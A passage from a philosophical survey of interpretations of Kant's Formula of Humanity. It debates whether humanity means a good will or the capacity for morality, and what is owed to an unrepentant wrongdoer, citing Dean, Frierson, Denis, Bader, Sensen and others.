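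The noun *Wert* alone proves little, since Kant uses it for market goods as well as persons. He says at 4:435 that what has a price has a relative *Wert* and what has dignity has an inner *Wert*. The adjective "absolute" is better evidence for Dean. Kant speaks of the "absolute worth" of the mere will at 4:394, and of something whose existence has an "absolute worth" at 4:428. A reader who saw the same phrase twice in a short book would naturally take it to mean the same thing both times. Glasgow can reply that "absolute" means only that a worth holds without restriction, and doesn't specify what kind of worth it is. This reading is possible, but Glasgow has to explain away the more obvious one.

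Dean's other argument rests on his view, taken from the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:57–64), that all value comes down to what a rational agent would choose. The trip to Egypt has relative value because only some people have reason to choose it. An end in itself has absolute value because everyone always has reason to make certain choices about it. Everyone also always has reason to accept moral principles and act on them, which is to maintain a good will. The same account therefore covers both an end in itself and a good will, and Dean sees no need for a separate category of moral status. Glasgow had cited John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism as a theory that makes such a status basic. Dean replies that Kant's conception of value is so different from Mill's that we can learn little about Kant from the comparison.

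Even if Dean is right about value, it does not follow that humanity is a good will. On his view, a good will has absolute value in the sense that everyone must choose to have one, whereas humanity has absolute value in the sense that nobody may destroy or deceive a being that has humanity. These are different requirements on choice, and nothing in the theory implies that they concern the same object.

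Bader draws the opposite conclusion from the same chapter. Kant says that an object of practical reason is a possible effect of freedom (5:57), and Bader infers that only states of affairs can be good. He thinks just two are good in themselves, that someone is happy and that someone has a good will. A person is not a state of affairs that others can produce, so calling humanity good would be a category mistake. Bader adds that each agent can bring about only her own good will, whereas everyone has to respect the same humanity. He therefore goes further than Glasgow, who still counts moral status as a kind of value.

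Dean's best reply to both is that bringing about and acknowledging are not so sharply distinct in practice. Glasgow himself says that the end in itself calls for "preserving, promoting and respecting rational agency". Someone who looks after an old orchard protects the existing trees, and also prunes them and plants new ones. But the distinction still holds, even though people often have both reasons at once, because a gardener may have reason not to cut down a tree even when there is no hope of making it bear more fruit.

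### Does Frierson remove the inconsistency?

Frierson proposes that the capacity for choice is always an end but not always good. This is close to Glasgow's view, but Frierson, unlike Glasgow, uses the capacity to explain the good will. In Frierson's reconstruction, a person's particular choices deserve respect only when respecting them is consistent with respecting everyone else's capacity to choose. A wholly good will makes only choices that pass this test, so its choices always deserve respect and it can never be bad in any way. Frierson therefore thinks we cannot say what a good will is without first assuming that the capacity for choice has value.

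Frierson's account removes the formal inconsistency and also avoids two of Dean's objections. The first, which Dean made against Korsgaard, is that humanity can't be both the power of choice, which every minimally rational agent has, and a good will, which some may lack. This does not apply to Frierson, who never says that humanity is a good will. Dean's second objection, about outweighing, does not apply either. On Frierson's view, the man who wants to hide his savings has a claim not to be lied to or locked up, but his plan has no claim that others would need to outweigh.

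Frierson's order of explanation is less clearly Kant's. In the first section of the *Groundwork*, Kant explains the good will by the motive of duty and then by the thought that one's principle should be fit to be a universal law (4:402), before he has said anything about humanity as an end. This shows that one can at least describe a good will without mentioning the value of choice. It is not conclusive, because Kant is working backwards from ordinary moral beliefs to what underlies them, and he may introduce the foundation late.

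Frierson also sets a much higher standard for a wholly good will than Dean sets for a good will. The bookkeeper does not meet Frierson's standard, and perhaps no human being does. Frierson might accept this, since Kant says that a will is absolutely good if it cannot be evil (4:437). Dean also has to explain how the bookkeeper's will can be good without qualification if it can choose badly. He would have to say that her commitment is always good, even when she fails to live up to it. That separates the commitment from the choices she makes while she has it, much as Frierson separates a capacity from its use.

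Frierson's solution is also incomplete because it does not decide between the end-setting and moral-capacity readings. He uses "capacity for choice" for the power to set ends "with or without additional capacities". The same reasoning would make Kant consistent whatever capacity we substituted for choice. For example, we could say without contradiction that musical talent is always an end but not always good. The consistency of Kant's claims shows only that humanity need not be a good will. To find out what humanity is, we need a reason why some particular capacity has a claim on everyone, and we have to look for that reason in what Kant says about autonomy and moral law.

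### Humanity as an idea of reason

Dean (2013), in *Humanity as an Idea, as an Ideal, and as an End*, starts instead from Kant's claim that the basic principle of morality comes from pure reason, independently of experience (4:409–410). Kant says the same of the Formula of Humanity in particular (4:431). Yet we seem to learn about human beings mostly by meeting them. If "humanity" names a feature that we observe in people, it is hard to see how it could figure in a principle of pure reason.

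Dean's solution relies on two terms, "idea" and "ideal", from the *Critique of Pure Reason* (cited by page of the first edition, A, or the second, B). An idea is a necessary concept of reason to which nothing in experience corresponds (A327). An ideal is the thought of an individual who fully matches an idea. Kant gives perfect humanity and virtue as examples of ideas (A568–569). The corresponding ideal is the wise man of the Stoics, who exists only in thought. We compare ourselves with him and try to improve, although we can never reach his standard.

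Dean argues that the humanity in Kant's formula is the idea of perfected reason and virtue. It includes the power to set ends, theoretical reason and the capacity to give oneself moral law, but also the habit of putting moral principles before inclination. These features matter because they belong to the only concept of humanity that reason can provide, not because we observe them in most people.

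Dean argues that reason can show us only what a properly functioning rational being is like, so it cannot provide the concept of a being that merely *can* act morally. He relies on a passage in which Kant refuses to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the law (6:226–227). Kant says that only acting in accordance with reason's own law is really an ability, and that the possibility of departing from it is an inability. We know from experience that people do depart from it, Kant says, but we cannot comprehend how. Dean compares his own conclusion to Kant's remark that a few stunted trees in a forest do not make up a special kind of plant (6:461).

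The textual evidence is mixed. Dean admits that when Kant introduces the Formula of Humanity, the word often translated as "idea" is *Vorstellung*, an ordinary term for any representation, not the technical *Idee*. But Kant uses *Idee* at 4:439, where he connects the dignity of humanity with respect for a mere idea. He also calls the kingdom of ends "only an ideal" (4:433). Its members are ends in themselves, so Dean thinks it natural that they are ideal too.

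This reading explains why Kant often describes humanity as something to live up to, and why he can demand respect for a vicious man whose deeds make him unworthy of it. According to Dean, we owe that respect to human beings as they fall under the rational concept, regardless of what we learn from experience about a particular individual. He explicitly concludes that Kant's ethics does not start from the claim that every human being we meet is an end in herself.

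That is hard to reconcile with the text of the formula, which requires us to respect humanity *in* the person of everyone. Kant also says that an end in itself is something whose *existence* has absolute worth (4:428), and an idea to which nothing in experience corresponds seems unlikely to be such a thing. Dean appeals to Kant's later definition of an end as the concept of an object insofar as the concept contains the basis of that object's actuality (5:180). But this definition describes ends that people produce, as an architect's concept of a house leads to the house. It fits the duty to perfect oneself but not the end in itself, which Kant expressly says is not to be produced (4:437).

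Reason also seems able to provide a less exalted concept than Dean allows. Kant says that we should derive moral laws from the universal concept of a rational being as such (4:412). He then explains that these laws are commands only for a will that does not necessarily follow them, and that "ought" does not apply to a perfect will (4:414). The Formula of Humanity is a command, so the beings subject to it must be able both to understand the law and to fail to obey it. Kant reaches this conclusion by analysing the concept of an imperative, not by observing people's bad behaviour.

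Dean calls the 2013 view largely compatible with his earlier one, but the two differ about the bookkeeper. On the earlier view, she had humanity despite her lapse. On the 2013 view, humanity is an idea of perfect virtue, so she falls short of it, as everyone does. Denis offers a way to reconcile the views. She reports that, for Dean, a person counts as having humanity only if she is committed to striving for the ideal. The bookkeeper has this commitment, and her colleague does not. But then the commitment to strive, rather than perfection itself, distinguishes people who are ends in themselves from those who are not, and Dean's argument that reason provides only perfected concepts does not support that distinction.

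Dean's reply to Denis at the end of the paper makes the problem clearer. Denis had argued that a person's own humanity places her under obligation. Since every human agent is under obligation, every human agent must have humanity, so humanity cannot be a good will. Dean answers that humanity is not a part or property of a person. On his view, a human being thought of as purely rational (Kant's *homo noumenon*) places obligations on the same human being thought of as part of nature (*homo phenomenon*). Dean quotes student notes from Kant's later lectures, in which Kant describes the lawgiver in us as an ideal, the human being "as he ought to be and can be" (27:593).

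The reply meets Denis's objection but raises another problem. If every human agent is under obligation, then we can think of every human agent in this way, including the colleague who would falsify his books for a large enough sum. If we owe respect to human beings insofar as they fall under the ideal, we owe it to him as well. Dean then needs to explain why the ideal applies to a dishonest bookkeeper and not to a horse, since neither lives up to it. The obvious difference, expressed in the last two words of the phrase Dean quotes, is that the bookkeeper can live up to it.

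## 2006 to 2010: what is owed to people without a good will

Suppose a financial adviser spent twelve years emptying the savings accounts of his elderly clients. He knew this was wrong. At his trial he calmly explained how he had picked people who rarely checked their statements, and he told the judge he would do it again if he thought he could get away with it. Four years into his sentence, he has shown no remorse. The prison doctor now wants to test a sedative by mixing it into the man's evening meal without telling him. It probably won't harm him, and the results may help thousands of patients.

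Most people would say that the doctor is about to use the prisoner merely as a means, which the Formula of Humanity forbids. But if humanity is a good will, the formula seems to protect only people who have one, and the prisoner is a committed wrongdoer. Dean raises this objection to his own reading in a chapter called "Is the Good Will Reading Just Too Hard to Swallow?". The worry, as Frierson quotes him, is that the formula so read "does not prohibit any kind of abuse" of agents without a good will (p. 91). Wolemonwu makes the same objection about criminals, citing 4:436 and 4:438 for the view that dignity is a prerogative that human beings, however they behave, have over all other natural beings.

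Dean accepts that the prisoner is not an end in himself but denies that we may therefore abuse him. He had already claimed in *What We Should Treat as an End in Itself* that there are reasons to treat most people with respect and concern, even if they do not "fully earn" it by having a good will. Since the prisoner has no standing of his own on Dean's reading, Dean looks for these reasons in our ignorance of other people's wills, in the prisoner's chance of reform, and in the rules that good people would agree on. If good wills are rarer than Dean thinks, most of us depend on these reasons for protection, just as the prisoner does.

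### Presuming a good will

Because nobody can be sure whether another person has a good will, Dean concludes that we must presume that others are ends in themselves, for roughly the reason an American court presumes a defendant innocent (p. 93). He returned to the point in *A Plausible Kantian Argument Against Moralism* (2012), arguing that for Kant we can never be certain that anyone's character, including our own, is good (4:407) or evil (6:20), and that only God can look into the heart (6:48).

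The court's presumption that the adviser was innocent ended when it convicted him. But Dean can reply that it convicted him of theft, not of lacking a good will. He points out in the 2012 paper that Kant thinks ordinary people judge the rightness of *actions* very well (4:404), and that the law deals with actions and their effects on others, not with motives. The prisoner's lack of remorse is also hard to interpret. Some people show none because they are ashamed, want to look tough, or are following a lawyer's advice to admit nothing.

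Frierson thinks Dean misreads Kant. He agrees that we can never know that we are good, but he thinks Kant allows us to tell reliably that other people are evil, and he finds the passages Dean cites ambiguous at best. One of them, 6:20, is indeed ambiguous. Kant warns there that we cannot observe the principles people act on, but he also says that to call someone evil, we would have to be able to infer an evil principle from several consciously evil actions, or even from one.

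Frierson's other objection works even if we can't be certain whether someone's will is good. If only good wills deserve respect, and there can be evidence that someone's will is evil, then we should do our best to tell the good from the evil. We might still give people the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, but we would also have good reason to find out what their wills are like. The adviser's case, moreover, is not very unclear.

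The 2012 paper contains a partial answer. Kant condemns spying on other people's morals and says we should throw a "veil of benevolence" over their faults (6:466). Dean argues that, for Kant, judging other people's characters harshly is a sign of one's own bad character and hinders one's own improvement. This argument gives a prison guard a good reason not to search for wickedness in a prisoner. It helps less when the prisoner has described his wickedness in open court, and it makes the guard's own character the reason for leaving him alone.

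The presumption also gives an odd account of what is wrong with drugging the prisoner. Suppose that he lacks a good will. Then the doctor risked using an end in itself merely as a means, but did not do so. He is like a driver who races through a village at night and hits nobody. The driver acted badly, but there is no injured pedestrian to complain. Most of us think that the prisoner does have a complaint, and that he would still have it if we knew that he lacked a good will.

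### The chance of reform

Dean's next answer is that a vicious person has all the ingredients of a good will, so we should not interfere with her acquiring one (p. 95). This is a plausible reason not to brutalise or humiliate prisoners, since such treatment may well harden them. Frierson thinks this answer is stronger than the presumption, because here Dean recognises some value in the mere capacity for a good will.

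Still, Frierson finds this argument too moralistic. If the prisoner asks for a chess set, the argument implies that the only reason to take his wish seriously is that doing so may help make him a better man. Frierson objects that we owe people more than that. He adds that the argument assumes a duty to promote other people's good wills, a duty that Kant explicitly denies (6:386).

The appeal to 6:386 damages Dean's position less than it seems to, because he agrees with Kant here. In his reply to Glasgow, Dean says that since nobody can directly control another person's choices, nobody has a duty to produce a better will in someone else. His answer requires only a duty not to interfere with someone's becoming good, and Kant recognises a duty not to tempt people into things for which their conscience would later torment them (6:394). But this narrower duty rules out fewer ways of treating the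 prisoner. If he never finds out about the sedative, it is hard to see how the sedative could interfere with his becoming good.

Frierson also sees a risk of manipulation. If outside influences affect whether someone acquires a good will, there is no reason to think that careful deceit and coercion would work worse than leaving him alone. For example, the prison chaplain might forge a letter from a victim's daughter describing how her mother spent her last winter in an unheated flat, and the prisoner might begin to feel guilty for the first time after reading it. If his chance of acquiring a good will is what matters, the forgery seems kind. Frierson takes the need to calculate whether such methods would improve someone's chances as good evidence against the good-will reading.

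Dean might deny that a forged letter could make anyone good. Kant holds that people must be able to become better because they ought to (6:50), and that they do so through a revolution in their own way of thinking. But if outside influences are that weak, beatings cannot prevent reform either, and the argument no longer rules them out. Dean would do better to say that obstructing reform is easier than causing it, just as a noisy neighbour can keep me awake but cannot make me fall asleep. This reply is reasonable and somewhat weakens the manipulation worry, but it does not show that the chaplain wrongs the prisoner by deceiving him.

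A further difficulty is explaining why the prisoner's possible good will gives us a duty to him. Dean grants that nobody has a duty to increase the number of rational beings, so the fact that a good will could come to exist does not by itself give us a duty. The natural answer is that the prisoner already exists and already has the capacity for a good will. But then something he has now, without a good will, gives other people reason to restrain themselves, which is the moral-capacity reading.

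### Rules that good people would agree on

Dean's remaining answer comes from his chapter on animals. It relies on what he calls moral constructivism, the view that the moral rules are those a hypothetical union of people with good wills would agree on. In choosing rules, the members have to give some weight to whatever the others care about. Most of them care about how people treat other sentient beings, including beings with no commitment to morality. Dean concludes that the union would have a reason to prohibit mistreating those beings (p. 187).

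Frierson thinks this argument has basically the right structure, but he objects that it makes protection depend on what good people happen to like. A person can have a good will without caring about animals or the wicked. He says that, given actual human sympathies, the rules would do much more for cats, dogs and baby seals than for suckerfish. The rules may also do little for the prisoner, since many people would feel more for a neglected dog than for a man who robbed pensioners. If the members of the union were indifferent to him, they would have no reason to forbid the sedative.

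Frierson is also troubled by how little weight Dean gives to bad people's harmless choices when they conflict with good people's choices, even when the good people choose badly. Suppose the prisoner wants the window shut, and a guard with a good will leaves it open out of spite. The guard's choice would apparently count for more than the prisoner's.

Dean could make the protection depend less on luck. The members of the union know that courts make mistakes and that their own children may turn out badly. They would be wise to agree on a rule that protects everybody, because any attempt to exclude the wicked would sometimes exclude the wrong people. Kant's procedure in *The Metaphysics of Morals* looks somewhat similar. As Dean notes in the 2012 paper, Kant first works out duties to human beings "as such" and considers differences in moral purity or depravity only when we apply those duties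 (6:468–469).

A rule of this kind would be fairly stable, but it would exist for the benefit of the members. Timmermann (2006), in *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended*, notes that some duties concern the agent's own person but derive from the rights or welfare of others, and he does not count these as duties to oneself. For example, a surgeon ought to sleep before an operation, but she owes this to her patients. In the same way, the doctor's duty not to drug the prisoner would concern the prisoner, but he would owe it to the members of the union. On Dean's account, the prisoner is in much the same position as animals are on Kant's. Kant holds that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy for other people, so we have duties with regard to animals but not to them (6:443).

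### Treating people as if they were ends in themselves

Frierson's most ambitious charge is that Dean's answers, if they worked, would refute Dean's own reading. Dean claims that Kant gives several reasons to treat all minimally rational beings "as if they are incomparably valuable ends in themselves" (p. 89). But in *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, Dean also makes value depend on rational choice (p. 45), and so says that talk of the value of rational nature is shorthand for how we have to treat it.

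On Dean's theory, if reason requires everyone to treat the prisoner as though he had unconditional value, then he does have it, because having it consists in nothing else. The contents of a suitcase, by contrast, don't depend on how anyone ought to treat it, so airport staff can be required to treat an abandoned suitcase as if it contained a bomb even when it contains only clothes. Dean's theory doesn't allow him to say that we must likewise treat the prisoner as if he had unconditional value even though he lacks it.

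He can escape the charge by distinguishing unconditional from conditional requirements. An end in itself gives every rational agent a reason in all circumstances. The prisoner's protection depends on what the doctor doesn't know, on what helps or hinders reform, and on what good people care about. A being that could tell who had a good will would not need the presumption. So the requirement to treat the prisoner well is conditional and does not imply that the prisoner has unconditional value.

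This reply makes Dean's position consistent, but then he has not shown that we must treat the prisoner as an end in himself. At most, he has shown that we should often treat the prisoner in similar ways. Frierson foresees this and says Dean must either weaken the requirement or choose between his theory of value and his reading of humanity.

### Denis on obligation

Dean might satisfy Frierson by finding better reasons for treating bad people well, but that would not answer Denis's objection in *Humanity, Obligation, and the Good Will*. She notes that Dean is mainly concerned with practical implications, such as showing that his reading does not condone mistreating the wicked. Her argument is about what a person must have to be under obligation at all.

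Kant discusses this when he raises a puzzle about duties to oneself (6:417–418). Anyone I owe something to can release me from the obligation. If I owe something to myself, it seems that I can release myself whenever I like, so I was never bound. Kant nevertheless insists that there are duties to oneself, because without them there would be no duties at all. I can be under an obligation to other people only if I also put myself under obligation, since the law that binds me comes from my own practical reason. He solves the puzzle by considering a human being both as part of nature and as a being with inner freedom. As a being with inner freedom, a person can have obligations to himself, which Kant explains as obligations to "the humanity in his own person".

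The adviser had a duty not to rob his clients, and he still has a duty not to rob anyone else. If obligation depends on humanity, he must have humanity. But if humanity were a good will, he would lack it, and his wickedness would exempt him from the duties he violated. Since a bad man clearly has duties, Denis concludes that humanity cannot be a good will.

The later reply about the purely rational human being would apply to the prisoner too, but Dean also has a simpler reply available. He thinks every competent adult has *Wille*, the side of the will that presents moral law, so the prisoner's own reason can bind him whether or not he is an end in himself. This seems adequate as an account of obligation, but to defend it as a reading of Kant, Dean would still have to explain why Kant names humanity as what a person is obligated to at 6:418.

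Dean admits that Kant does not always use "humanity" in one sense, so he could say that it means something else in this passage. Denis thinks the surrounding text makes this difficult. Kant says that the whole doctrine of duties should represent a human being in terms of his humanity (6:239), which suggests that he means the same thing by "humanity" throughout. In that sentence he also mentions the human being's capacity for freedom. Kant holds that only a person can place anyone under obligation (6:442), and he connects personhood with the same freedom. Dean therefore has to say that the prisoner is a person but has no humanity.

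Fasoro, who defends Dean, quotes a remark from a student's notes on Kant's ethics lectures that seems to support Dean. According to the notes, Kant said that someone who violates his duties to himself has lost his humanity and is no longer suited to perform duties to others (27:341). Fasoro infers that a person must respect the humanity in himself before he can be an object of respect for others. But someone unfit to perform a duty can still be bound by it. A ferry captain who is too drunk to steer, for example, is still responsible for his passengers.

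Another text that Fasoro quotes counts against his conclusion. In a December 1792 letter to Johann Benjamin Erhard, Kant writes that the moral law forbids me to let others misuse me, just as it forbids me to misuse them (11:399). The passage makes no exception for bad people. So if the prisoner discovered what was in his food, he would have a duty to object. It is hard to see why he would have that duty if the doctor were not obliged to respect anything about him.

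The prisoner is also a problem for one of Dean's arguments for his own reading. According to Fasoro, Dean thinks that only the good-will reading gives people a reason never to act immorally. If an agent's humanity is her good will, she could lose her most valuable possession by acting immorally, whereas she would keep a mere capacity whatever she did (p. 45). That may restrain a decent person who is tempted. But the prisoner has already lost his good will, so he can't lose it by planning another fraud. Dean could reply that the prisoner has a good will to gain, but a defender of the capacity reading can say the same.

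### Rights

Denis's point about rights does not depend on the theory of obligation. Kant says that each human being has one original right by virtue of his humanity (6:237). It is the right to be free from subjection to someone else's choice, as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone. A state may imprison a thief to protect other people's freedom, but it doesn't follow that he has no rights left.

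If humanity were a good will, the adviser would have lacked this right from the day he put self-interest above morality, perhaps years before he stole anything. His neighbours could have locked him in a cellar without violating any right he had by virtue of his humanity. To decide whether he had the right, a court would have to examine his motives. Yet Dean himself stresses that law, for Kant, deals with people's outward actions and does not involve establishing their motives (6:229–231).

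Dean could instead base the prisoner's rights on the rules that good people would agree on. The prisoner's right not to be drugged would then rest on an agreement among other people. Denis allows that this approach might provide rights for all or most human beings, but she objects that it does nothing for their dignity and does not fit Kant's account, in which rights ultimately rest on the humanity of each agent.

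Kant discusses a case similar to the doctor's experiment. Some physicians propose to spare a condemned criminal's life if he agrees to dangerous tests and survives them (6:332). Kant says that a court would reject the proposal with contempt, because justice is no longer justice if anyone can buy it. He is objecting to the bargain, and his criminal has at least consented. The criminal's innate personality is what protects him (6:331), and Kant does not make that protection depend on remorse.

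## 2000 to 2026: the capacity for morality as the ground of dignity

If the unrepentant adviser has a claim not to be drugged, something other than a good will must give it to him, and the usual answer is his capacity for morality. In Hill's 1980 article this capacity was one item on a list, and Paton called it a good will. Later writers base the claim on this capacity alone, so they have to say exactly what it is and why it should matter in someone who never uses it.

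### Leaving end-setting out

Rawls's picture of persons as makers of plans had helped to popularise the end-setting reading, but he thought that Kant's formula was about our moral nature. Kahn reports in *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of ‘Humanity’* that Rawls, in his *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy* (2000), leaves the general capacity to set ends out of the humanity we must treat as an end. Rawls still gave that capacity an important place in his own political philosophy, where the power to form a view of the good life is one of citizens' two moral powers.

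Guyer's objection that Rawls then has to bring in true human needs may be weaker than it sounds. When Kant states the duty of beneficence, he speaks of promoting the happiness of people in need (6:453), and Bader also takes the duty to cover only people in need. Guyer also objects that Rawls cannot easily explain how morality is connected with happiness, which is harder to answer. Kant's kingdom of ends includes its members' private ends (4:433), and some of these, such as a wish to grow dahlias, are not true needs. Rawls's best answer is probably the one available against Wood, that our private ends count because they are ours and we count because of our moral capacity.

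Kumar describes three other versions of the moral-capacity reading. Henry Allison defines the capacity as the ability to recognise and obey the categorical imperative, and says that anyone with this ability is subject to the moral law, whether or not they obey it. Jens Timmermann thinks rational beings are special because of their capacity to choose moral ends freely. Barbara Herman argues that a rational nature can be the original source of its own reasons. In her view, the categorical imperative is the only principle that reason can give itself, so being such a source amounts to being able to act morally. A merchant who only ever considers profit gets his reasons from his wish for money, but on Herman's account he still has dignity because he is able to act on reasons that don't come from that wish.

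According to *The 'New Kant' on the Fundamental Value of Rational Nature* (Fasoro 2018), Herman also holds that the value of rational nature does not come in degrees, so a person with a good will has no more dignity than anyone else. But people differ in moral insight and self-control, much as they differ in their ability to plan. If differences in planning ability make end-setting a poor basis for equal dignity, differences in moral ability should make the capacity for morality a poor basis too.

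Rawls had suggested in *A Theory of Justice* that people who have a capacity to different degrees can still be equal in having it, just as all the points inside a circle are equally inside it although some are nearer the centre. Allison's definition fits this answer because the moral law either binds someone or does not. A man with a quick temper may find it harder to keep his promises than his placid sister does, but he has just as much of a duty to keep them. A defender of end-setting could give the same answer by counting everyone who can set ends at all as equal. So equality does not favour either reading, and the moral-capacity reading has to rely on what Kant says about the moral law.

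### What "capacity" can mean

Suppose Aino grew up speaking Finnish, moved to Lisbon, and has not spoken it for twenty years. She has a developed ability that she does not use. Her newborn nephew in Turku cannot speak any language, but he has a predisposition to do so, because he was born with the human endowment for language and in ordinary surroundings will be talking in about two years. A crow has neither the ability nor the predisposition. It could come to speak Finnish only in the very thin sense that we can imagine scientists rebuilding its brain so that it could learn. Aristotle drew a similar distinction between someone who could learn grammar and someone who knows it but isn't thinking about it.

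"Capacity" can have all of these senses in the case of morality too, and who has dignity depends on which one we choose. If dignity requires a developed ability, the adviser has it, because he understands what he did to his clients and could have acted on that understanding, just as Aino could answer in Finnish if she chose to. A newborn would not. If a predisposition is enough, both have dignity. If being able to acquire the ability through some change is enough, then the crow also has dignity, and so does a reasoner that lacks all moral capacity but that someone could redesign to have it. This last sense would erase the sharp line Kant saw between persons and things.

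Few people would openly defend the last sense. But many things make a good will possible, and a writer who says only that the capacity matters because it is one of them can easily imply that sense without meaning to.

Kant's vocabulary does not settle whether he meant an ability or a predisposition. He speaks of a *Fähigkeit* to give universal law (4:440), which sounds like a working ability. In the *Religion* he speaks of an *Anlage*, or predisposition, to personality, and he calls personality itself a susceptibility to respect for the law (6:27). His reason for respecting a vicious man is that the man can never entirely lose the predisposition to good (6:463). Kahn says he follows the convention of not distinguishing a predisposition to humanity from humanity itself. This makes no difference for adult wrongdoers, because they have both the predisposition and the ability.

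The choice does affect how the reading can be defended. Earlier I answered Dean that someone with the capacity for morality can already recognise reasons to act well, whatever the unused capacity is worth. That is true of the adviser but not of a newborn, who recognises no reasons. Anyone who grounds dignity in the predisposition therefore needs another answer to the acorn objection.

### The good will of a scoundrel

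Schönecker and Schmidt (2018), in *Kant's Ground-Thesis. On Dignity and Value in the Groundwork*, take autonomy to be the ground of dignity, and they think every human being has autonomy because every human being has what they call a noumenally good will. This is the will considered purely as a rational power, apart from desires. It gives the moral law and wills what is good. They call it a practically good will when it has prevailed over inclination in a person who acts from duty, and a holy will in a being such as God, who has no contrary inclinations.

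Schönecker and Schmidt insist that the noumenally good will, considered in itself, is more than an ability, because it actually wills the good. For human beings, who also have desires, it is the capacity to act morally. Kant similarly claims that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning at all, wishes he were honest and kind when someone shows him examples of honesty and kindness (4:454). This is doubtful as psychology, since the adviser heard a good deal about honesty at his trial and gave no sign of any such wish. Schönecker and Schmidt can reply that they are describing what his reason demands, not what he feels, but then it is less clear that *he* wills anything good.

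On their view, Kant uses "end in itself" and "dignity" on two levels. Everyone has dignity on the first level because everyone has a noumenally good will. A person who also has a practically good will is an end in itself in an elevated sense. The adviser therefore keeps the dignity that requires others to respect him and lacks only the further dignity of a virtuous person.

Their main argument against putting all dignity on the second level comes from Kant's comparison of hypothetical and categorical imperatives (4:427–428). If I want to bake bread, that end gives me a reason to buy flour, and without some such end there would be no hypothetical imperative. Similarly, they argue, an end in itself gives everyone a reason that does not depend on what they want, and without such an end there would be no categorical imperative. A practically good will cannot be this end, because such a will already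 follows the categorical imperative.

One could turn this argument against autonomy too, since autonomy is the giving of that same imperative, and Schönecker and Schmidt accept that it is not independent of the moral law. But a law must exist before anyone can obey it, whereas it can exist together with the giving of it. So their argument still counts against the good will, though it will not satisfy someone who wants a ground for morality that can be described without mentioning morality.

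They add, more simply, that Kant says rational beings are persons because their *nature* already marks them out as ends in themselves (4:428). People have to acquire a practically good will, so it isn't part of their nature.

Calling the adviser's capacity a good will has an advantage over Paton's talk of potential value, because it locates the adviser's dignity in something he actually has. It also seems to reconcile Kant's two claims about value, since everyone who is an end in itself then has a good will. But this works only if the good will in Kant's opening pages is the noumenal one, and the will he praises there makes an effort and acts from duty. Bader warns against this confusion. He says that every human being has a pure will, but that a good will is a disposition a person has only if she subordinates self-love to duty.

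### Rank instead of worth

Schönecker and Schmidt were responding to Oliver Sensen, who denies that respect for persons rests on any value they have. Kumar reports that Sensen counts 111 uses of "dignity" in Kant's published works and takes the word to mean that one thing is raised above others. On this reading, a teacher has dignity in a classroom, and mathematics has it among the disciplines. Freedom raises human beings above the rest of nature, and Sensen calls this elevation their initial dignity, which they realise by being morally good.

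Neither rank explains why we should respect anyone. Sensen holds that we must respect people because the moral law commands it, and that saying they have absolute worth only describes how a perfectly rational being would value them. Baiasu, in *Dignity, Law and Value*, calls this the Strong Priority Thesis because it puts the law before all value. The thesis has a clear basis in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Kant says that the moral law must come first and determine what is good (5:62–63).

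The adviser therefore keeps his initial dignity but fails to realise it. Even if he somehow lost his initial dignity too, he would still have a claim to respect, since on this view that claim does not come from his dignity.

Schönecker and Schmidt object that rank needs a standard. I can be taller than my brother only because I have a certain height of my own. Many animals run faster than we do, but we don't think this puts them above us, so calling human beings higher presupposes that freedom has value and speed does not. This seems right about comparisons of merit, but some ranks don't depend on merit. A court of appeal stands above a trial court because the law lets it overturn the trial court's decisions, even if its judges are no better. Sensen could say that persons stand above things in this way, because the moral law lets us use things as we please but not persons.

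The dispute over the text centers on a sentence we have already seen, that nothing has any worth except what the law determines for it (4:436). Taken alone, it supports Sensen. Schönecker and Schmidt point out that in the next sentence Kant replaces "the law" with "the lawgiving", and explains the dignity of this lawgiving as an unconditional and incomparable worth. They infer that whatever gives worth to everything else must have worth of its own. I think they are right that Kant is not speaking only of the law itself here, but they do not show, or claim to show, that the worth of lawgiving comes before the law.

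Sensen also has to explain why the law requires respect for the adviser but not for a horse. He can hardly explain this without mentioning that the adviser is free and can act morally. So the capacity for morality still distinguishes those who must be respected, even if it isn't a value that justifies respecting them.

### Who counts when a principle has to hold for everyone

Bader agrees with Sensen that dignity is not a value, but he gives it a larger role. He argues partly from trade-offs. Suppose that, by drugging the adviser, the prison doctor could stop two other doctors from drugging their prisoners. If dignity were a value to promote, the doctor should drug the adviser, since one violation is better than two. Bader cites Robert Nozick's remark that Kant would then have told us to minimise the use of humanity as a mere means. Kant actually tells each of us not to use humanity that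 way.

Defenders of value can reply that some values call for respect rather than promotion. Bader answers that a single value could not then ground both the duty not to deceive people and the duty to help them, because we respect things that exist and promote states of affairs that do not exist yet. This answer is less convincing, because an existing person can ground both duties. If I care about a friend, she is the reason I keep her secrets and the reason I drive her to the airport. I promote her catching the plane, but I do it for her sake.

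Bader's positive account builds on his point that the Formula of Universal Law does not itself specify who "everyone" is. In his view, to have dignity is to be one of those who count. Stones and crows do not count, because they cannot act on principles. Bader also excludes a harder case, a being that can act on principles but has no capacity for morality. Such a being could act on principles that happen to be fit for everyone, as the shopkeeper does when he charges a fair price, but it could not adopt them *because* they are fit for everyone. Bader admits that the idea of a universal law may not settle the matter by itself, and thinks the further restriction comes from pure practical reason. He adds that even if every being that sets ends can in fact act morally, setting ends would still not explain its dignity.

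He then explains why wrongdoers count. The moral law is reciprocal, so it governs how those who count treat one another. If the adviser did not count, his clients would owe him nothing, but he would also have owed them nothing, so he would have done no wrong by robbing them.

Dean might deny that duties must be mutual, since a private has to obey a sergeant who does not have to obey him. But the sergeant's orders are not laws the private gives himself. A law that told the adviser what to do while treating him as a thing would also be an order from outside, and Kant thinks only a law we give ourselves can bind us morally.

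The point is clearer with duties to oneself. Bader argues that someone who uses himself merely as a means shows that he has a bad will. If only people with a good will counted as ends, he would have had no duty to treat himself as one, and so would have violated no duty. Dean can partly answer this, because his standard allows lapses and a person might have had a good will until the moment he did wrong. But this answer does not cover a man who gave up his good will years ago, since on Dean's view nothing that man did to himself could be a wrong against himself.

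On Bader's account, then, a wrongdoer keeps his full dignity even though he lacks a good will, the only thing that is good without limitation.

### Dignity that conduct can take away

Hay's *Respect-Worthiness and Dignity* (2012) starts from the same worry about duties to oneself. Her example is Tralala, a young woman in a Hubert Selby story who lures drunken soldiers, robs them, and mocks one victim as he sobs. Tralala's life falls apart, and the story ends with a group of men raping her. Hay thinks that Tralala has lost something of great value through the way she has lived, and that nothing she did or could have done would justify the rape.

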